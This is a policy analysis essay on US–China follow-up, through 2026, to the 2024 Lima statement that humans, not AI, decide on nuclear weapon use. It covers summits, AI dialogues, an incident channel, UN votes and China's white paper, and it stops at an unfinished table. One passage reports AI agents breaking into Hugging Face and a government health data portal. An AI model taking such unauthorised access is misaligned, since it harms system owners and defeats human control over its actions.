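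Biden had abandoned his re-election campaign in July, and both governments knew that he would leave office in January, which explains the timing well. The Alabama public radio station WBHM (2024) reported that his goal in Lima was to emphasise stability during the transfer of power. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded that Xi met him "upon request", which may be only a diplomatic formula but suggests that the American side took the initiative. Xi also had an interest in stability, but he was not simply doing Biden a favour before he left office. The Lowy Institute noted that the Chinese readout included an unusually frank warning about a United States that "always says one thing but does another". It read this as a message to Trump and probably a sign of frustration with Biden's team.

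The deadline best explains the minimal wording when combined with China's preference for general principles. Beijing would affirm that humans must decide but would not adopt Washington's rules for the steps around the decision, and by November the Americans had no later meeting at which to ask for more. The deadline alone cannot explain which words the negotiators left out. It also cannot be a sufficient explanation, because Biden's team wanted a nuclear commitment when the leaders met at Woodside a year earlier and did not get one. The combined explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with what both governments said publicly and does not require a hidden Chinese plan for automation. The part about the deadline would be wrong if the short sentence turned out to date from before July 2024, when Biden still hoped for a second term.

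## Official contacts from January 2025 to December 2026

Jake Sullivan hoped that the Trump administration would build on the Lima statement. The natural way to do so was for working-level officials to define "human control" or extend the commitment to warning systems and other parts of nuclear command. Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and their governments resumed formal talks on AI after a long gap. But the main published accounts of these contacts do not mention nuclear command.

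| Date and place | Who met | Reported subjects | Nuclear command named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Trump and Xi | Tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl; nuclear testing and non-proliferation | No |
| 14–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Trade, Taiwan, an AI dialogue, Trump's "denuclearization" proposal | No |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng | Trade; "AI-related issues" | No |
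| Late September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | Trade, an AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents | No |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Trade, Taiwan, AI | No |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin | Nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel, international courts | No |
| 27 November 2026 (planned) | Teams from both governments | AI | Not in the advance reports |

"No" in the last column means only that the subject does not appear in the reported agenda or outcome. The participants may still have discussed it.

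### Twenty-eight months without formal AI talks

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 was the last formal exchange on AI for more than two years. In May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that the two governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since then. The newsletter also credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. This is doubtful, because Reuters reported that the talks were generally believed not to have covered nuclear decisions, and Sullivan was pursuing the matter separately with Wang Yi.

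The first meeting between Trump and Xi in this period was mostly about trade. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* reports that they talked for about an hour and 40 minutes in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The senior American officials present included Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the Chinese officials included Wang and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Afterwards, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in TAG24's *China issues official response to Trump's meeting with Xi* said that the presidents had agreed to cooperate more in "economic, trade, energy, and other fields". Neither report mentions any discussion of AI.

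The United States and China moved towards official talks on AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The newsletter reports that China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors.

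Washington and Beijing can both want to keep an advanced model away from terrorists without telling each other anything about their own armed forces. But following up on the Lima statement would require each government to discuss its own conduct, because the statement concerned what each might do with its own weapons.

Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, met He in New York. Xinhua called the meeting "consultations on economic and trade issues" in its report, which China Daily published the next day as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The report covers AI in one short sentence at the end, which lists no topics.

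China's Commerce Ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first of a new series, but the Geneva talks had come before it. McGuire complained that Beijing had sent diplomats to meet American technical experts in Geneva. In New York, trade negotiators led both sides. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint, describes Bessent as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China.

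This arrangement makes detailed work on nuclear command less likely. Neither the Treasury nor He's trade team operates nuclear weapons or could explain how an officer checks a missile warning. They could invite people who can, but the reports of the New York meeting do not mention any defence officials. However, Bessent and He both have direct access to their presidents, so either could pass on a proposal quickly.

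### The channel for AI incidents

Five days after the New York talks, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House released a fact sheet on what the leaders had agreed. It announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" that would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, includes both items and also gives November as the month.

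The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" in its account. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check American statements that "both sides agreed" against what China published.

Neither government had publicly explained what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who sent comments to AFP, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. He said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree how serious an incident must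 be before one notifies the other.

In the summer of 2026, for example, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

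Such a channel could matter for nuclear weapons even if nobody designed it for that purpose. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network that also carried missile-warning data, Chinese officers might see the intrusion as preparation for a strike, since an attacker would want to disable the warning system first. A message from Washington could correct that impression, but only after the company had noticed the problem and told its government, which would probably take hours or days. The channel might therefore help to calm a crisis that built up slowly, but it would be of little use during a missile's thirty-minute flight.

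Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson, whom VOA also interviewed, raised nuclear command, saying that if an incident affected it or similarly critical infrastructure, the communication should quickly reach both leaders. She was speaking as a scholar, so her remark is not evidence that either government planned to use the channel this way.

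### The dialogue planned for November

On 10 November 2026 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, that work on the new AI dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said it was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings. AFP reported that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release "and for keeping human judgment firmly in command".

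That last phrase resembles the Lima statement but does not mention weapons, and it could apply to a bank, a power grid or a missile. Bessent presumably chose it to describe a general principle. It shows that, nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the American side intended to raise human control with China.

A Chinese preview was more concrete. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that people close to the Chinese negotiators had explained that time in September was very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggested three directions for the talks:

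- classifying AI risks by type and severity, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major" risk or a serious loss of control;
- settling which incidents a government must report, how soon, and with what information;
- placing AI governance in a broader framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

Nuclear command is not on this list. The incident rules might eventually apply to it, but only if the governments agreed to include military systems.

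The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that by 21 November the two governments had formally confirmed that the dialogue would meet on 27 November. It also reported that preparations were under way as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) discussed what the two countries should talk about next. A photo caption in the commentary still gave the date of the next dialogue as November.

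These reports show that the two governments planned a meeting, but they came out before the 27th, so they do not show whether it took place. The planned date is not enough to assume that it did, since Bessent's earlier timetable for the talks had slipped by more than two months. The leaders' conversation at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November was separate from the dialogue, so it does not show whether the meeting took place either.

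### Nuclear talks

The United States and China were holding no regular nuclear talks when Trump took office. China had broken off bilateral talks on nuclear risk reduction in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). When Xi affirmed the sentence on human control in Lima four months later, his government was still refusing to continue the talks in which officials would most naturally have worked out its meaning.

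Trump wanted more than risk reduction. In August 2025 he told reporters in the Oval Office that he had discussed limits on nuclear weapons with Putin and would bring China into the process. He thought China would be ready to take part, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Тръмп и Путин обсъдили ядреното разоръжаване на Русия* (2025). China had consistently rejected three-way arms reductions.

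Nuclear testing, a separate issue from human control over the use of nuclear weapons, caused friction around the Busan meeting. Minutes before he met Xi, Trump wrote online that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Gulf News said it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles that carry warheads. TAG24 reported that the two leaders touched on testing and non-proliferation, and that the Chinese foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to respect the test-ban treaty.

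A more detailed exchange may have taken place in early 2026. In April Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had "provided detailed proposals to Russia and China". He also mentioned proposals among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and said they covered possible first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Human control of nuclear decisions would fit under risk reduction, but Yeaw did not mention it. Davenport adds that diplomatic sources could not confirm that the United States had delivered a written proposal.

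At the Beijing summit in May, Trump presented Xi with what he called a "denuclearization" proposal. He told reporters that he had received "a very positive response" but did not want to say that anybody had committed. In his statement on the visit, Wang said that the presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the White House repeated two days later. Wang's statement did not mention nuclear arms control.

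Davenport reads the Chinese formula as a description of the whole relationship, including politics and economics. It does not require either country to do anything with its nuclear forces. In arms control, "strategic stability" usually has a narrower meaning, a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. If Xi and Trump had agreed on that, it would have been important for nuclear command because false alarms would be less dangerous.

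US arms sales to Taiwan, China's reason for stopping the talks in 2024, were also still an issue. During the May 2026 visit, an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, according to Reuters, was awaiting Trump's signature. Trump told Fox News that he was holding it back and called it "a very good negotiating chip", but he did not say that he would trade it for nuclear talks.

### The three-power declaration

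Trump, Xi and Putin made the clearest nuclear commitment of the period when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

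Unlike the Lima statement, the promise of a dialogue commits the governments to talk, but it leaves open when they will meet, at what level and about which risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for action on disarmament diplomacy. Wang said that the three countries would maintain coordination at working level, so some follow-up was expected.

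China still opposed three-way arms reductions, but it was now willing to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia together. The United States could use such talks to raise human control of nuclear weapons again.

Russia's presence could help or hinder this. Three-way talks would remove the worry, which Sullivan attributed to Beijing, that bilateral talks would separate China from Russia. But if Russia again opposed language on human control, China would have a reason to avoid the subject.

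*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries published similar versions of the declaration, which differed mainly in the order in which they listed the leaders and countries. The three governments were evidently able to agree on a text about nuclear weapons and release it on the same day. No such text supported the claim Bessent made about military AI the next day.

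### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had met separately for about an hour earlier on 19 November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

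Of these three versions, the first covers "any" military decision that an AI makes, while the other two cover only "major" actions or operations. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile. Under a literal reading of the first version, a sailor would have to approve each shot, which might be too slow to save the ship. Bessent therefore more likely meant large operations and used "any" loosely in a live interview.

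His account differs from the Lima statement in several ways:

| | Lima statement | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions by AI, or major military operations |
| AI named | Not in the sentence itself | Yes |
| The human's part | "control" | "involved" |
| American source | White House readout | A television interview |
| Chinese source | Foreign ministry readouts with the same sentence | No matching text |

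Bessent's version covers major military operations, a much wider subject than the Lima statement's. These would include an attack on an airfield or a blockade, neither of which the Lima statement covers. They would also include a nuclear strike, so Bessent's version would cover the decision to use nuclear weapons without naming it.

However, the requirement is looser. A general who spent one minute approving an AI system's plan to strike a thousand targets would be "involved" but would hardly control the decision. Bessent's wording would therefore be a weaker commitment than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 if it were applied to nuclear weapons.

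Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without a clear definition of which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said that China's armed forces had sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. A country that gains an advantage from speed has a reason to minimize the time humans spend on each decision.

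Bessent may also have been describing a principle that neither military intended to apply strictly. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Such a command could still involve humans in major operations, but its purpose is to let machines do more.

### How credible the claim is

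VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The closest wording is a sentence in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention armed forces or nuclear weapons. It presents the remark as Xi's own view, but describes other points, such as an action plan for the relationship, as joint.

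Trump's own remarks support part of Bessent's account. They confirm that he and Xi discussed AI and agreed on something general. He told NBC that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. At the White House on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", and the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported him as saying that he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safety measures together. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not mention military decisions in any of these remarks.

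Bessent was well placed to know what had been said, because he had led the AI talks with He and travelled to Asia with the president. He had announced on 10 November that he wanted to discuss human judgement with the Chinese, which makes it more plausible that the subject came up. But he had a reason to present the trip favourably. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements at a time when, according to The Korea Times, Trump's diplomacy in Asia had produced few tangible results.

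The leaders may have agreed on the military point in conversation without writing it down. Xi may instead have said only what Xinhua reported, and Bessent may have had military uses in mind and assumed that Xi's words covered them. Or Xi may have accepted the military point but not wanted it published. The public evidence is consistent with all three explanations. A Chinese text or a second American witness would help show which is correct, but Beijing does not appear to have commented on the claim, and the White House did not respond to a request for comment before Frudd's article was published.

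Earlier in the year, after the May summit, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Davenport reports that Chinese statements did not affirm either point. Bessent's claim is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the White House's written account, because neither government had put his claim in writing.

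News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons. He mentioned this separately from military AI. Biden and Xi had linked the two subjects in Lima, but Bessent gave no sign that anyone did so in Shenzhen.

### Military talks

The White House readout from Lima listed several military channels that the leaders wanted to keep open, and some contact continued in 2025. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai in early April to discuss safety at sea. Hegseth spoke by video with Dong Jun, China's defence minister, on 9 September, and they met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, the day after the Busan summit. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels to prevent incidents from escalating.

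The public summaries of these contacts covered disputes such as Taiwan and encounters between ships and aircraft, but did not list human control of nuclear weapons as a topic. The Shanghai talks were unlikely to cover it because naval officers who discuss how to avoid collisions are not responsible for nuclear command. The defence ministers could have raised it, but their call was short and covered the whole military relationship, which left little time for a one-sentence statement agreed under the previous US administration.

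This list of contacts for the two years is incomplete. The military record is the least certain of the three because defence officials can hold technical discussions without publishing the agenda.

### Restatements and unofficial work

Neither the three-power declaration nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting repeats the Lima statement, though the summits of 2026 were the obvious occasions to reaffirm it. Press reports of the September fact sheet and its Chinese counterpart contain nothing like it either. In its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop, but as a unilateral policy.

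Trump's known remarks on AI from this period do not refer to the sentence either. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he said of super intelligence that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful", but opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it. These remarks do not contradict the Lima statement. An official in either country may have repeated the sentence in a little-noticed speech or reply to a journalist.

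Unofficial contacts continued. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a core participant in the Track 2 talks, among others, for its autumn 2026 article and concluded that prospects for cooperation had improved in recent months. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings in October about the official dialogue. The Tsinghua scholars who meet Brookings in Track 2 talks had already published proposals for extending the nuclear commitment, so the participants probably knew the subject. But Track 2 talks are usually confidential, and a scholar's proposal does not show that an official has adopted it.

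On 12 November 2026 Beijing also hosted a "US-China Political Dialogue", where people from American political parties and business met Chinese party and government officials, scholars and others. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes general discussion of how the two countries should get along, but reports nothing about AI or nuclear weapons.

### No meeting, or none disclosed

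The evidence that officials did not meet is strongest for the AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026. An outside newsletter said in May 2026 that there had been no formal discussion, and China's Commerce Ministry later described the September exchange as the first, which suggests there was no formal round in between. Officials could still have discussed AI privately.

The evidence on nuclear talks is more mixed. China publicly ended the risk-reduction talks in 2024, and in November 2026 the three leaders wrote that their countries "will conduct" a dialogue, which suggests that they did not think one was under way. But Yeaw's proposals were a contact that might have remained unknown if he had not mentioned them in a speech.

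Private talks in 2025 or 2026 could have left little public evidence. Sullivan and Wang apparently discussed the wording of the Lima statement for about a year, and the public learned almost nothing about those talks until the statement appeared. However, Biden's officials were also appealing to China in public during that time. In its known statements, the Trump administration has shown more interest in reducing arsenals and keeping AI models from non-state actors than in the wording agreed at Lima.

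Follow-up on trade was much more visible than follow-up on the nuclear statement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a US–China Board of Trade, established after the May summit, first met by video on 13 November. China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week and said that an agricultural working group would convene soon. Neither government is known to have announced a comparable body, a date or a responsible official for human control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

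## China's positions in other forums before and after Lima

If the Lima statement marked a change in Chinese policy, the change should also be visible outside China's talks with the United States, in its votes on UN resolutions, its policy papers, and its decisions on whether to join international declarations on military AI. This record begins well before 16 November 2024, so it can be used to compare China's positions before and after the statement, which the two governments' accounts of Lima cannot.

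### Three readings and what each predicts

The most ambitious reading is that Xi made a new commitment in Lima by accepting, for the first time, that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If so, China would be expected to repeat the commitment to other countries and to support texts that extended it. It has done this with its no-first-use pledge, and in July 2024 it again asked the other nuclear powers for a treaty or a political statement on no first use. Niu argues that such pledges are harder for Beijing to abandon because it has both made them unilaterally and promoted them in multilateral forums.

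Alternatively, Xi may have openly stated a position China already held. If so, Chinese texts from before Lima should imply the principle, and later texts should use much the same language. There should be no burst of new activity, because the policy would not have changed.

Alternatively, the statement may have been a limited bilateral gesture. Xi may have affirmed it to Biden for reasons to do with the United States, without his government intending to take it further. If so, China would stay silent or abstain when other countries raised the subject.

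Beijing could have already held the view in the statement and still have meant its endorsement as a bilateral gesture, without being willing to apply that view more widely. Only the reading that the statement was a new commitment requires a shift in Chinese policy.

### What China had said before November 2024

Chinese officials had called for human control of AI before Lima, though in general terms. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries should prevent "autonomous machine killing" and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. This memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, collects evidence of China's willingness to cooperate,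 but the only statement it lists about nuclear weapons is the Lima statement.

Zhang's words imply the Lima principle, because a government that wants people to be able to stop an AI system at critical moments would hardly make an exception for a nuclear launch. The defence ministry's November 2023 wording on "relevant weapon systems" also implies it, if nuclear missiles count as relevant. But Beijing did not explicitly apply the principle to nuclear weapons. Experts consulted by GZERO Media before Lima said China had signalled to the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding direct official statements on AI and nuclear weapons.

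China also did not endorse the American Political Declaration on military AI. However, the final text no longer contained the nuclear statement, so the lack of endorsement is poor evidence of China's view on nuclear decisions.

China's response to the Seoul text of September 2024 is harder to reconcile with the reading that its position in Lima was an old one. Officials from nearly 100 countries attended the REAIM summit in Seoul, and about 60 of the countries adopted its non-binding "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not adopt the document. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to an AFP report in Fortune.

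Reports by AFP and GZERO Media made the refusal look more sweeping than it was. Both quoted the nuclear line as calling for human control and involvement for "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". The omitted words limited the line to actions critical to informing and executing a decision. Even with that limit, it is much broader than the Lima statement. A government could believe that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons and still decline to promise human involvement in every critical step before and after that decision.

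About 40 other countries at the summit did not adopt the text either, and presumably few of them opposed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's absence from the list shows that it would not accept this text in this setting, but not that it rejected the narrower principle it affirmed two months later.

### The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command

A year after Lima, Mexico brought a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address those risks.

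The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the Lima statement in its preamble and urges "other similar explicit declarations". Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain" human control, while the Assembly took note of their affirmation to "maintain" it, which sounds slightly more like a promise. The Assembly also placed the affirmation in the context of military AI, as the Chinese spokesperson's overview had.

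The operative paragraphs go well beyond what the two presidents said:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, with or without AI.

- It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies stating that these systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The second part is close to the Lima statement.

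- It asks those states to explain how they put the policies into practice and to inform relevant forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows.

- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

None of this is legally binding. Mexico told the committee that the text created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. Egypt, which voted in favour, later complained that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

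The First Committee vote was 115 in favour and 8 against, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* names the eight as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The final Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour; China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

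China therefore abstained on a resolution that cited its own president's position with approval. The abstention is weak evidence of whether China still accepts the Lima statement, although a country that had just adopted a new policy and wanted others to follow it would be expected to vote for the resolution. Britain, France and the United States had all made broader promises than China and still voted against the resolution, which shows that a government can oppose it without giving up the principle. The resolution also quoted the British and French promise to keep humans involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States, the other party to the Lima statement, repeated its policy of keeping a human in the loop five months after the vote.

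### Why China may have abstained

Other governments explained why they did not support the text. Russia told the committee that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons and as part of a wider discussion of strategic stability. It considered the initiative premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. According to RSIS, Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Among supporters with a similar complaint, Australia wanted more balance, and Switzerland said the text could have been clearer about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

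RSIS adds that China's reasoning "was similar to that of the other" nuclear-weapon states, but it does not quote a Chinese statement. Russia's reasons differed from those of the three Western powers, so the comparison does not show whether Beijing objected to the forum, the undefined terms or the neglect of AI's benefits. China spoke at the 30 October meeting where Russia explained its vote, but only about a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament.

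A Chinese white paper suggests a further reason. The State Council Information Office released *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) on 27 November 2025, four days before the Assembly voted. It says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances, and that no measures to reduce nuclear risks "can be universally applied" because the nuclear-weapon states' forces and policies differ so much. Mexico's text demanded the same thing of every nuclear-armed state and urged them to publish policies on their command systems. A diplomat following the white paper would have found it hard to vote for either request, even while fully agreeing that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

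This explanation would also account for the difference between China's positions in Lima and New York. In Lima, Xi affirmed a general principle without disclosing anything, while the resolution urged governments to explain how they would apply it. The explanation is still an inference from a document that does not discuss the resolution.

### The general resolution on military AI

China behaved differently on military AI as a whole. The Assembly also adopted a resolution on that subject, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations summary names all ten countries that opposed it or abstained, and China is not among them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. A vote in favour is much more likely because 177 of the 193 member states were recorded as voting, and particularly because China had already submitted a paper under the previous year's resolution on the same subject.

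The United States and Russia both voted against this resolution, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The Chinese disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke there in June 2026. So China does not generally avoid UN discussions of military AI, and it was apparently willing to support a text that the United States opposed. But it did not support the resolution on nuclear command.

These votes are misleading as a direct measure of policy. The United States supported the Seoul text in September 2024 and opposed both UN resolutions in December 2025. Judged on votes alone, it retreated much further than China, although its declared policy on nuclear decisions remained in place.

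### The white paper of November 2025

The white paper is a better test of whether the Lima statement was a new Chinese commitment, because Beijing chose everything in it and had a full year after Lima to add a sentence on human control. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes it as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years and notes that Chinese experts had expected it for more than a year.

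Neither the nuclear section nor the section on military AI mentions the Lima statement. The nuclear section reaffirms no first use and describes a highly centralised command whose units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Since the Commission is made up of people, this amounts to a description of human control, but the document does not connect it with AI. It also describes China's work to improve its early warning, command and control, and "rapid response". These are largely the systems that the Seoul text and Mexico's resolution would cover but the Lima statement does not.

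In the military AI section of its arms control white paper, the Chinese government wrote that human beings must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. This wording is nearly the same as the defence ministry's in 2023, and "relevant" is again undefined. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* reports the position more broadly, as a requirement that AI systems "must always remain under human control", but the official English text limits the requirement to weapons.

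According to Alessandro Pascolini's Padova analysis, the paper essentially restates China's known nuclear positions, while its chapter on emerging fields, including AI, is new. Human control of nuclear decisions could have gone into either part. Neither part indicates that Xi had ever spoken about AI and nuclear weapons together, as he did in Lima.

The omission is more noticeable because the white paper lists other declarations, including the 1998 non-targeting pledge with the United States. Like the Lima statement, that pledge was brief and impossible to verify, so Beijing does not leave out such statements on principle. However, the white paper cites the pledge in a passage about no first use, where the Lima statement would have been out of place. The Lima statement would have fit better among China's confidence-building measures, next to the notification of its September 2024 missile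 test.

The paper may also have left out the Biden–Xi statement for political reasons. It repeatedly blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for the arms race and the decline of arms control. Praise for a joint statement with Washington would have fitted poorly with that message, especially one agreed under a president who had since left office. The omission is evidence that Beijing did not see the statement as a new commitment it wanted to promote, but much weaker evidence that Beijing no longer accepted the principle of human control.

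### The five nuclear powers

China had another convenient opportunity to propose the same wording, this time to the other recognised nuclear-weapon states. It coordinated the five states' meetings from August 2024 to August 2025, and about nine months of that term remained after Biden and Xi met. Russia was the only other member likely to need persuading.

According to the white paper, China's term promoted communication about nuclear policies and trust among the five, but the paper does not mention any text on AI. China may have raised the matter privately without success. Russia later said that countries lacked a shared understanding of human control, which suggests that Russia would have been reluctant to cooperate.

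If definitions were the problem, China was well placed to help. By its own account, it had led the five nuclear-weapon states in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, meant to prevent misunderstandings. Adding an entry on "human control" would not have limited any weapons or revealed any secrets. It would have defined the term, which Biden and Xi did not do in Lima, and that may be one reason some governments would prefer not to write one.

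### Could the sponsor or the forum be the problem?

China may accept the principle of human control but reject a particular text because of who wrote it or which forum adopted it. If so, its behaviour at Seoul and at the UN would reflect diplomatic concerns and reveal very little about its nuclear policy.

India abstained on Mexico's resolution while stating that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It said the subject needed further deliberation and that AI might improve nuclear command. India's position is nearly the same as the one in the Lima statement, and it cast the same vote as China.

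China told the committee that it favoured the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons but would vote against Japan's resolution on the way to a world without them. It said that Japan had ignored its amendments, that parts of the text were unbalanced, and that some countries were trying to turn transparency measures into uniform standards. The resolution's sponsor clearly mattered too, since China also accused the Japanese government of distorting the history of the Second World War.

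In its white paper, China insists that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms. That objection fits the Seoul summit fairly well, since South Korea, an American ally, hosted it, and Britain and the Netherlands were among the co-hosts. But China had endorsed a more general call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, so the forum alone had not prevented it from endorsing a document.

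The sponsor's identity explains China's position on the UN resolution less well. Mexico, the sponsor, has no nuclear weapons and is not a military rival of China. The General Assembly is also part of the UN system that Beijing says should lead on these subjects. And in Lima, China had accepted a sentence that the United States, its main rival, had been urging on it for more than a year. If China's position depended mainly on the sponsor, the Lima statement should have been the hardest text for it to accept.

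The content of the texts explains the pattern better. China did not support the Seoul and UN texts, which covered the systems around the nuclear decision, but it did support the Lima text, which covered only the decision itself. This distinction holds both before and after November 2024, as one would expect if China's position had not changed. But three texts are a small sample, and the Lima statement also differed from the others in being bilateral and including no request for further explanation.

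### Scoring the readings

The table shows how each part of the record bears on the three readings. "For" means the evidence is more likely if the reading is correct, and "against" means it is less likely.

| Date and forum | What China said or did | New commitment | Old view said aloud | Bilateral gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Lima** | | | | |
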